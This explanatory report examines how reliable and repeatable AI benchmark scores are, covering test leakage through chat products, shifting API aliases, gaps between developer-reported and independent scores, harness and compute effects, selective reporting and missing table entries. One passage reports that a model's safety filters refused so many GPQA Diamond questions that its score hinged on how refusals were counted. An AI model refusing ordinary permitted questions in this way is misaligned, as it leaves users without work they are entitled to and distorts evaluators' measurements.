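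The count covers data that OpenAI could have used for training, whether or not it did. Where a paper didn't mention sampling, the reviewers assumed that its authors had entered the whole dataset. They found no sign that any testers had opted out of training, but a paper might not mention opting out. Many of the papers date from before ChatGPT got an API in March 2023, after which use of the web interface fell quickly.

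Leaving out the answer key reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Balloccu and colleagues argue that benchmark questions with instructions are useful training material even without answers. Some testers had also supplied answers, either as examples or so ChatGPT could grade other systems.

Testers now have more control over their data, but the options differ by product. By January 2024, OpenAI let ChatGPT users opt out of training. In 2025, Epoch AI could turn off both storage and training in the Gemini app. Kirgis and colleagues also used new accounts and ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept one conversation from influencing the next. A technical problem made temporary chats unavailable for o3-pro when it launched in June 2025. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for a time, and opting out of training does not by itself remove the questions from a company's computers.

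### Are API results any easier to repeat?

API models also change and disappear, so moving a test to the API doesn't guarantee that someone can repeat it. Repeatability depends heavily on whether the tester uses a dated model name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", or an alias, such as "gpt-4o". *LLM Code Smells* (2026) says that an alias can move to a newer version.

An alias can be as unstable as a chat page. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Kirgis and colleagues tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. OpenAI offers that alias to let developers test the model used in ChatGPT, so it presumably changes when ChatGPT does.

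All nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered versioned names in their APIs, but only two published a list showing which version each alias currently stood for. Undated names aren't always aliases. Anthropic has used them for fixed versions since the Claude 4.6 generation.

The evidence that versioned models stay the same is fairly good but incomplete. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 API endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They recorded the log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible token, and compared the averages from neighbouring 24-hour periods:

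S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. The researchers flagged a change if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected models that anyone can download and run. They found one among xAI's 14 endpoints, on Grok 4, and none among OpenAI's 19. Observation of the OpenAI endpoints totaled 6.9 years. If changes happen at random, finding none in that time is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint a year (3 ÷ 6.9, at 95 percent confidence). The method works only for models that return log probabilities, and it can't distinguish a new model from a change in the servers.

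Setting the randomness to zero doesn't guarantee that a result can be obtained again, because it only reduces variation within one version of a model. Developers also retire dated versions, though another host may keep them longer. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. A tester who switches hosts should rerun some of the old questions, because filters and numerical precision can differ.

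| Aim | Dated API version | API alias | Web interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same run | Usually possible until the version retires | Possible until the alias moves | Possible until any part of the product changes |
| Re-measure the same system | Possible with new prompts and settings until retirement | Possible for as long as the alias stays put | Possible for a short time, with limited control |
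| Test a successor | Possible, often side by side with the old version | Possible, but often only against saved answers | Possible, but often only against saved answers |

### Which records to keep

Once a web product has changed, the tester's records are the only evidence of how it behaved. Balloccu and colleagues found that only 62 of the 212 relevant papers gave the model version or, for web tests, the dates of the experiment. The following records are easy to keep during a hand run but hard to reconstruct later.

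| Record | Use after the product has changed |
|---|---|
| Date and time of each question | Check the run against release notes and reports of faults |
| Subscription plan and region | Work out which models and features the account could use |
| Mode, and the model named with each reply | Find switches to another model |
| Settings for search, tools, memory and data use | Compare the run with other tests and judge the risk of leaks |
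| Full prompts and replies, including follow-up questions | Grade the answers again or correct a mistake in the answer key |
| Screenshots | Confirm the mode and settings if the text doesn't show them |
| Number of retries and the reason for each | Recalculate the score under a stricter rule |
| Copies of the web pages cited | Check whether an agent found the answer online |

Dates are especially useful because companies may explain a problem only after the run. A tester who used Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could later use them to separate the answers from before and after 29 August, when one of the faults became more common. That check would be impossible with only an overall score and the month.

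Evaluators who keep full replies can also correct a score without access to the old system. When Epoch AI found a mistake in its grader for one FrontierMath problem in January 2026, it could give GPT-5 Pro credit for an answer from the previous autumn.

However, publishing all these records can undermine later tests, because a deep research agent can find the questions, and perhaps the answers, in a public transcript. For a secret benchmark, testers can publish the dates, settings and retry counts, and share the transcripts only with people who agree not to redistribute them.

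## How accurate are the scores that developers report for their own systems?

On GPQA Diamond, a short multiple-choice test, developers report scores close to those that outsiders get. Scores on long tasks are harder to report accurately, because the harness and the computing budget can change the result by ten points or more. Systems that outsiders can hardly access often have no independent score to compare with the developer's.

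### A check on eight models

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were released between 2023 and 2025. The published scores came mostly from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used an outside tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

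| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

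The standard error describes the uncertainty in Epoch AI's own score. To test each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error. For GPT-5, that gives 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.5. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would be significant at the usual 5 percent level, but no model's result was beyond 1.

This is weaker than showing that the scores are the same. Depending on the model, a developer could have reported a score 4 to 6 points too high and still passed.

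The test was also less sensitive than it could have been. Standard errors of 2 to 3 points are about right for using 198 questions to predict performance on other questions of the same kind. But the developers and Epoch AI presumably used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would raise both scores equally. Only the variation between runs matters for this comparison, and Epoch AI reduces its share of that variation by testing most models 16 times.

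Leaving out Mistral, six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured, and the average difference was 1.1 points. Based on Epoch AI's standard errors, that average has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters only when comparing models with nearly equal scores.

Epoch AI notes that developers could raise their scores through majority voting, but it found no evidence that any had. Its check could easily miss a gain of two or three points, so it rules out only large inflation.

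GPQA Diamond also leaves developers little room to influence the score. In its newsletter Gradient Updates, Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running the test. The programs word their instructions to the model differently, and their default randomness settings range from 0 to 1. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, different prompts and settings gave averages between 74 and 80 percent, but repeated runs of the same program varied about as much. Anyone with API access can also rerun the test and expose a false score.

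### Why honest scores differ

The harness matters more on long tasks. Epoch AI found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Developers have good reason to use a harness that suits their own model, while outside testers often use one simple harness for every model, so the developer's score may be higher without either score being wrong. A shared harness is better for comparing models, though a tuned one better shows what a model can do.

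The API format can also affect scores. Many companies accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, which lets testers reuse one script but may leave out some features. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own format and the OpenAI one on tau-bench, a test with simulated users.

Developers may also count attempts differently. For one set of hacking puzzles, OpenAI makes 16 attempts and reports pass@12, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), whereas many similar tests report pass@1. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt would score 20 percent on pass@1 and about 93 percent on pass@12, which measures the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

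Developers sometimes leave out part of a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure issues. A model that solves 334 of those 477 scores 70 percent. On the full test, it could score from 67 percent, if it failed all 23 missing problems, to 71 percent, if it solved them all. The omission matters little if the missing problems are typical, but problems that are hard to set up may also be harder than average to solve, and leaving them out would then inflate the score.

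Even the computer a model works on can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had treated this as a strict limit and shut down any sandbox that exceeded it, even for a moment. As many as 6 percent of tasks failed for technical reasons, and the scores did not match the official leaderboard, which allows short bursts above the limit.

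Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource settings. Technical failures fell from 5.8 percent under the strict limit to 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources. The score changed by an amount small enough to be due to chance, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, technical failures fell to 0.5 percent and the score was 6 points higher than under the strict limit.

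By that stage, the extra memory was both preventing crashes and helping the model solve tasks. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard software packages. That works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the sandbox runs out of memory before the model starts writing its solution.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such tests unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. The advice is sensible, but the 3-point margin comes mainly from one benchmark, and a test that needs more memory might require a wider margin.

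Developers have another advantage because they can reserve machines for their tests, while outsiders share the public API with other customers. Anthropic noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, but it had not measured this formally.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

One well-known gap between a developer's score and an outside score involves o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. OpenAI's chief research officer said o3 could solve more than 25 percent of FrontierMath when it used a great deal of computing. According to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10 percent on 18 April 2025.

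Epoch AI suggested three possible reasons why its result for o3 differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Ten percent of 290 problems is 29, and even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, o3 would have solved only 16 percent of that set. The difference in computing power probably explains more, especially as OpenAI had described its own setting as aggressive.

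The released o3 also differed from the preview version that ARC Prize had tested. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the foundation said the released o3 was tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing than the preview. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released version also did significantly worse than the preview on ARC Prize's own tests.

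The December score was therefore probably accurate for the version tested, which was never released to customers. It misled people who took it as a forecast of how the released version would perform. A developer can prevent this confusion by repeating the test on the released version and publishing both scores.

OpenAI's links to FrontierMath gave outsiders another reason to doubt o3's record score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the company's funding of the benchmark became public only when it announced the record. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open about this. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems, so it could in principle have trained o3 on them.

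A later result is mildly reassuring. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on Tier 4, the model solved 10 of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had held back from OpenAI, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model would probably have done better on those. However, this was a different model on a harder set of problems, so the result doesn't settle the question for o3.

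### When the outside score was too low

An outside test can also put the developer at a disadvantage. In July 2026, OpenAI challenged ARC Prize's score of 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI used the public games, so its results are not directly comparable with that score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's.

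The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again at every move from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When its reasoning was kept and older material was summarised, the model needed about a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer started afresh at each move. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so it had not designed them for this test.

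Before this, ARC Prize had studied 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to see how they played. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models had scored below 1 percent. That analysis prompted OpenAI to examine GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and OpenAI concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that testers may not use a harness built for the benchmark but may use general settings available to every API user. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this was acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder seems right to interpret this as a concession that ARC Prize's score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

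OpenAI's result on the public games doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's settings multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games by 2.9. If they had the same effect on the hidden games, its score there would rise from 7.8 to about 22 percent, still below Opus 5's 30.2 percent. This is a rough estimate, and Opus 5 might also have done better with other settings.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter on the hidden games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own memory features:

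| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Reasoning effort greatly affected scores with the standard harness but barely changed them with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7 percent run cost about $26,000. A developer that used only the Provider Adapter would have reported a true score, but readers would not have learned how much it depended on the model's memory between moves.

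Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent. That is still far above 7.8 percent, so the article's title overstates the harness's role.

OpenAI looked for a fault because its score was surprisingly low. A developer has less reason to look for mistakes that make its score too high, so the corrections developers propose probably raise their scores more often than lower them.

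### Choosing which results to publish

A developer's table can make a system look better than it is even if every score in it is accurate. The company can leave out tests on which its model did badly, which is one reason some cells are missing. It can also try several versions or settings and report only the best result.

Reporting only the best of several versions' scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance makes each version's score vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five versions will score on average about 2.3 points above their true ability, and the best of 20 about 3.7 points above.

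OpenAI may have chosen the setting with the higher score when it reported GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. Fortune (2026) reports that a draft of the announcement gave 98.6 percent, while the published page gave 99.99. ARC Prize had measured 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 at high effort, the best of its six settings. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. A gain of about one point hardly matters here, but it could change the ranking of models with close scores.

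Other scores changed after the announcement was published. It listed Claude Fable 5.1's score on one test as 87.8 percent early in the afternoon of 3 September, 78 percent about three hours later, and 83 percent the next day. Someone copying the table by hand could have recorded any of these, and the date alone would not distinguish the first two because both appeared on the same day.

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is a more serious case. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

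Suppose one version scores 80 percent in mathematics and 60 in programming, while another scores 60 in mathematics and 80 in programming. A table that takes the better score from each test shows 80 percent in both subjects, although neither version achieved that. LeCun was not a neutral source, since he was leaving to found his own company and, as The Decoder reports, sharply criticised Meta in the interview. But his account fits the accusations Meta faced when it released the model.

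Llama 4 Maverick had passed Epoch AI's GPQA check, although its reported score was 2.8 points above Epoch AI's, the largest excess of the eight. Checking one benchmark cannot show whether a company used a different version of its model on another.

### How often testers disagree

Reuel and colleagues examined published scores on a much larger scale. Their database for Evaluation Cards covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Of its 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2 percent have results from only one party, so the database has no second party's results to compare them with.

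Many of the scores come from outside leaderboards, so fewer than 98 percent are self-reported. The developer is the only source for 15.1 percent of the results on agent benchmarks, 12.5 percent on general benchmarks and 0.8 percent on safety benchmarks. Unchecked developer scores are therefore most common on agent benchmarks, where the harness affects scores most.

In 181 groups of results, different organisations reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. Their scores differed by more than 5 percent in 94 of these groups (51.9 percent). Reuel and colleagues give a much lower figure, 7.2 percent, for all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, but those pairs probably include many whose scores could not be compared directly. The 51.9 percent is more informative about comparable scores, but 181 groups is a small sample, and it may not be typical if testers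 tend to recheck prominent models or surprising results.

Disagreement alone does not prove that developers inflate their scores. Two runs of the same system with identical settings could differ by more than the 5 percent threshold by chance, since two extra correct answers on a 30-question test raise the score by 6.7 points. The count also includes cases where the developer's score may be the lower one, and possibly cases where both scores come from outsiders.

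Outside testers also make mistakes that lower scores. When Epoch AI ran open models through several hosting companies, some requests failed because of usage limits and some replies arrived empty or cut off. One host ignored the reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts had more trouble with a newer model than with an established one. Testers want to publish as soon as a model is released, so an early outside score can be too low even if the developer's score is right.

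Better evidence of inflation would be developers regularly reporting higher scores than outsiders get with the same questions, harness and settings. The GPQA comparison comes closest to such a test, and the developers' scores in it were about one point higher on average.

Missing information usually prevents a close comparison. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported. On average, the developers' entries filled 0.0 percent of the basic fields needed for a rerun, and the outsiders' filled 16.6 percent.

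Developers probably disclose more than the zero suggests. Google DeepMind, for example, states that it used the default randomness setting for many of its Gemini scores. Software fills part of the database by converting the records of standard harnesses, which can contain the settings, whereas a developer may mention them only in a footnote. But outsiders disclose little too, so readers often lack the details needed to repeat either kind of score.

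### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Anthropic described the model as a leap in both finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Most outsiders could not test this claim, so in June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to assess exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

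Anthropic supplied some of this evidence itself. SCONE-Bench, one of the four benchmarks that contributed most to the lead, is Anthropic's own test on faulty financial programs. Epoch AI entered a score of 100 percent for Mythos Preview because Anthropic said the model had exploited every vulnerability it faced. For ExploitBench, another of the four, Epoch AI used full records of the runs for other models but had to take Mythos Preview's results from the benchmark's website.

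The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks on computer networks, and described it as a step up over previous models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model completed one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while all other models failed every time. Epoch AI could not include that result in its index because the institute had not published the model's average progress through the attack.

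Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5, partly because the name covered two versions. Some testers had used an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. The early tests therefore understated what users got, unlike the tests of o3, which used a preview stronger than the released model.

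Anthropic's claim about finding weaknesses is harder to assess, and the public evidence supports it less well than the claim about exploiting them. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for such work, so the organisations may have found more partly because they searched more. In the heavily tested software library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very capable at finding vulnerabilities but earlier models had already been good at it.

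### Who tested Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician?

In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI co-mathematician, a system that uses several AI agents to work on research mathematics, had solved 23 of 48 problems (48 percent) on FrontierMath Tier 4. The developers published the score in their paper, *AI co-mathematician* (2026), but Epoch AI ran the test independently, entering the problems by hand in the web interface and collecting the answers itself. The developers did not see the problems or watch the system's workspace during the test.

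The developers prepared a special mode for benchmarks. In normal use, the system discusses the task with its user, asks for help when it gets stuck and writes long reports. In this mode, it received only the problem and had to return one final answer within 48 hours.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model inside the co-mathematician, had scored 19 percent. The paper credits the improvement to parallel lines of work, repeated reviews and better tools. Those features probably helped, but the co-mathematician also had no limit on tokens or model calls, whereas Epoch AI's usual harness limits tokens, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the design from that of extra computing. The co-mathematician's score also has a wide Wilson interval, from 34 to 62 percent, because the test had only 48 problems.

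The same paper also reports the developers' own test, in which the co-mathematician did better than a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini Deep Think on 100 unpublished research problems that Google had collected. Outsiders don't have these problems, and Epoch AI has not described a blind test for this result. A comparison table that labels every score in the paper "reported by Google" would not distinguish this result from the one that Epoch AI described as blind-tested.

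The 48 percent score dates from before Epoch AI corrected Tier 4 in June 2026. The newsletter abvx reports that the co-mathematician scored roughly 75.6 percent on the corrected version, which would be 31 of the 41 private problems that remained by Epoch AI's count. If the newsletter's figure is right, the faults in the old test made the system look considerably weaker than it was.

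## How can systems be ranked when some of their scores are missing?

Ranking systems with missing scores requires an assumption about what those scores would have been. Even leaving them out of an average involves such an assumption, and it can determine which system comes first. Better methods also rely on assumptions, and none of them can correct a wrong score already in the table.

### A table with eight blanks

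A comparison of web research agents from September 2025 has most of the usual problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSailor-V2*, compared an agent they had built at Alibaba with closed systems and with open-weight ones, whose trained networks anyone can download. They used five tests. BrowseComp-EN asks for facts that are hard to find on the English-language web, and BrowseComp-ZH does the same in Chinese. xbench-DeepSearch also tests web search, GAIA sets practical questions that require tools, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers expert knowledge in many subjects. These are the scores of the closed systems and of WebSailor-V2:

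| System | BrowseComp-EN | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 49.7 | 58.1 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 | 29.1 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 20.3 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch ‡ | 51.5 | 42.9 | – | 67.4 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 ‡ | 18.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi-Researcher ‡ | – | – | 69.0 | – | 26.9 |
| WebSailor-V2 | 35.3 | 44.1 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 30.6 |

According to the caption, ‡ marks closed systems that the team "manually evaluated through their websites", but some of the marked scores come from the systems' own papers. Readers therefore can't tell hand-run scores from copied ones. The mark also appears beside three open-weight models, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which don't fit the caption's description. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025), the paper on the agent's first version, labelled its scores more clearly. It put an asterisk beside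 two web products in a chart and stated separately that a score for GPT-4o came from OpenAI.

The caption attributes the dashes to cost, but in the text Li and colleagues write that they didn't run every test because some closed systems were not fully accessible by API. Both reasons may be true, since testing by hand takes paid time. The pattern of the dashes suggests that access mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which have no ‡, have all five scores, while the three closed systems with a ‡ account for all eight dashes. One of those three, Claude Opus 4, was sold through Anthropic's API at a higher price than Sonnet 4, so its four dashes probably reflect cost.

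Some systems are missing from the table altogether. Of the eight closed systems named in the text as baselines, only Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and DeepResearch have a row. The research products of Google, Anthropic, Perplexity, xAI and ByteDance do not. A missing row is easier to overlook than a dash, and it can matter more. In a separate chart, for a test of research reports that has a public leaderboard, Google's agent scored 49.7 and WebSailor-V2 scored 48.9.

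*BrowseMaster* (2025), a paper on another web agent, also attributes some systems' missing scores to limited API access. To save money, its developers tested their agent on a random sample of 200 questions from each BrowseComp test, so even a column with no missing scores could compare results on different questions.

### Where DeepResearch's four scores came from

Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), not the WebSailor-V2 team, measured the 42.9 on BrowseComp-ZH by hand. In *BrowseComp-ZH*, they had people enter the benchmark's 289 questions in the web interfaces of several search products and save the replies. Because the products often ignored instructions about the answer format, people also picked out the answers and checked them against the key. For standalone models, a program extracted the answers and GPT-4o graded them.

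With 289 questions, a score of 42.9 has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so WebSailor-V2's 1.2-point lead on this test could easily be due to chance. DeepResearch may also have had a small advantage, because Zhou and colleagues used several leading systems, apparently including DeepResearch, to find questions with more than one valid answer. They dropped 115 of 404 candidates as a result, removing questions on which those systems could have given a valid answer and still lost the point.

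The GAIA and HLE scores are self-reported. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gives 67.36 percent on GAIA for a single attempt and 72.57 percent when the system answered 64 times and submitted the consensus. Li and colleagues rightly copied the single-attempt score, since they report their own agent's results that way. But they tested WebSailor-V2 on 103 text-only questions, while GAIA also includes tasks that require images or other media. WebSailor-V2's 74.1 and deep research's 67.4 in the GAIA column therefore come from different sets of questions.

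OpenAI reports that the model behind deep research scored 26.6 percent on HLE using a browser and Python. WebSailor-V2 is built on a text-only model, so its score of 30.6 percent presumably excludes the questions with images.

The origin of DeepResearch's 51.5 on BrowseComp-EN is less certain. According to a chart caption for this test, the scores come from official release reports or, where there were none, from the team's own tests with its own browsing tools. An outsider could not attach those tools to DeepResearch in ChatGPT, so the score most likely comes from OpenAI, which also created the benchmark.

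OpenAI therefore probably measured three of the four scores, and another research team obtained the fourth by hand. There is no sign that Li and colleagues ran DeepResearch through its website to get any of these scores, despite the ‡.

Developers often copy their rivals' scores from other reports. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 from 64 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of the 40, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores. In 19 of those 22, they also reran some of the rivals, so copied and newly measured scores could appear in the same table. The developers reran every rival with one set-up in only 8 of the 40 reports.

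Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements, but no person has checked the coding. The two agreed about copying in 82 percent of the reports, so the true number of reports with copied scores could differ from 22 by a few. Türkoğlu accepts copying because developers cannot run some rival systems, but he asks them to label the copied scores.

### How one blank changes the order

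Li and colleagues don't publish an average, but a reader who wants to know which system is better overall may well calculate one. WebSailor-V2's five scores average 51.6 and DeepResearch's four average 47.1, so WebSailor-V2 leads by 4.5 points.

On the four tests for which both systems have scores, the order is reversed. DeepResearch still averages 47.1, but WebSailor-V2 averages 46.0. WebSailor-V2's overall average is higher because it includes a score of 73.7 on xbench, a fairly easy test for which DeepResearch has no score.

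DeepResearch's average lead on the four shared tests is also unreliable. It depends entirely on a 16.2-point lead on BrowseComp-EN, and the BrowseComp-EN score has the least certain origin. WebSailor-V2 scored higher on the other three tests, by 1.2, 4.0 and 6.7 points.

Averaging the available scores is even worse for Claude Opus 4. Its only score is 18.8, on the test where Claude Sonnet 4 scored lowest, so it would rank far below Sonnet 4, whose five scores average 38.9. Yet Opus 4 beat Sonnet 4 on that test by 18.8 to 12.2.

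### Why a score is missing matters

Suppose a developer's system scores 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 percent on five tests, an average of 60. If a disk failure destroys two of the results, the average of the other three could be from 50 to 70, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. If the developer leaves out the two lowest results, the average is 70. If a hundred developers did the same, their averages would all be too high, so collecting more data of this kind would not correct the error.

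Statisticians call scores "missing completely at random" if the gaps are unrelated to any of the scores, as when a disk failure erases a random set of results. They call scores "missing not at random" if the gaps depend on the missing scores themselves, even after accounting for everything the table shows. A third case, confusingly called "missing at random", is when the gaps depend only on things the reader can see. Suppose testers skip expensive systems, and expensive systems tend to be better. Good systems will then have more missing scores, but a reader who knows the prices can compare systems of similar price. This works only if, among systems that cost the same, the gaps are unrelated to the scores.

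Gaps due to access can be of this kind if the table states the access route. But companies have often kept their strongest settings off the API, so the scores missing for lack of access may be unusually high. When a developer leaves out a score because it expected a poor result, the missing score is low, and readers can't tell this from the rest of the table.

Safety refusals depend on the subject of the question, so the gaps they leave in the data are not completely random. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless lists them among the causes of completely random gaps, along with slow connections and rate limits, though the label is reasonable for rate limits. Claude Fable 5's filters, for example, refused so many GPQA Diamond questions that its score depended heavily on how testers counted the refusals.

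In February 2026, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Deep Think with rival models. It found no published scores for the rivals on four contests, so it tested them through their APIs. It left Claude Opus 4.6 out of the mathematics and chemistry olympiads because the model returned empty replies, and it left GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, out of the Codeforces programming problems because the connection kept timing out.

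Leaving these three cells blank was fairer to the rivals than entering zeros. It was also better than averaging the replies that arrived, since those would probably have come mainly from easier problems. But Google DeepMind doesn't say how many requests failed, so readers can't judge how close the rivals came to a usable score.

Scores can be missing even when a model has an API. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, has a July 2026 table that lists five of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, on five tests. Thirteen of the 25 cells are empty, and GPT-5.5 has a score only on BrowseComp.

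Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, point out that "not reported" can mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer ran it and kept the result private, that the developer left it out for strategic reasons, or that the test did not apply. Their own table compares Sarvam-105B, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, with the best score reported for any of four leading models, and it has blanks where the true score is almost certainly high.

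| Test | Best leading model | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | – | 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | – | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6 | 81.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 78.7 |
| HLE with tools | 64.7 | 11.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5 | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2 | – |
| **Mean of available scores** | **74.6** | **72.2** |
| **Mean of the three shared tests** | **83.5** | **57.2** |

The developers of the leading models no longer report MMLU and MATH-500 because strong models score close to the maximum on them. Sarvam-105B has scores on both tests, so it gets credit that its rivals don't. It has no score on the two ARC-AGI tests, one of which is hard even for the best models. It is 2.4 points behind when all available scores are counted, but 26 points behind when only the shared tests are.

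### Comparing only shared tests

The simplest method is to rank systems using only the tests that all of them took. This assumes that those tests represent the abilities the reader cares about, and it works well when few results are missing. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 language models by how repetitive their writing is, lacked only 1.15 percent of the outputs, but the gaps were concentrated in a few places. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, lacked 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs. When the researchers rescored the models using only the scenarios that every model had completed, the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same. Seven models in the middle moved, each within its published margin of error.

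In the WebSailor-V2 table, there is nothing left to compare. No test has a score for all five closed systems.

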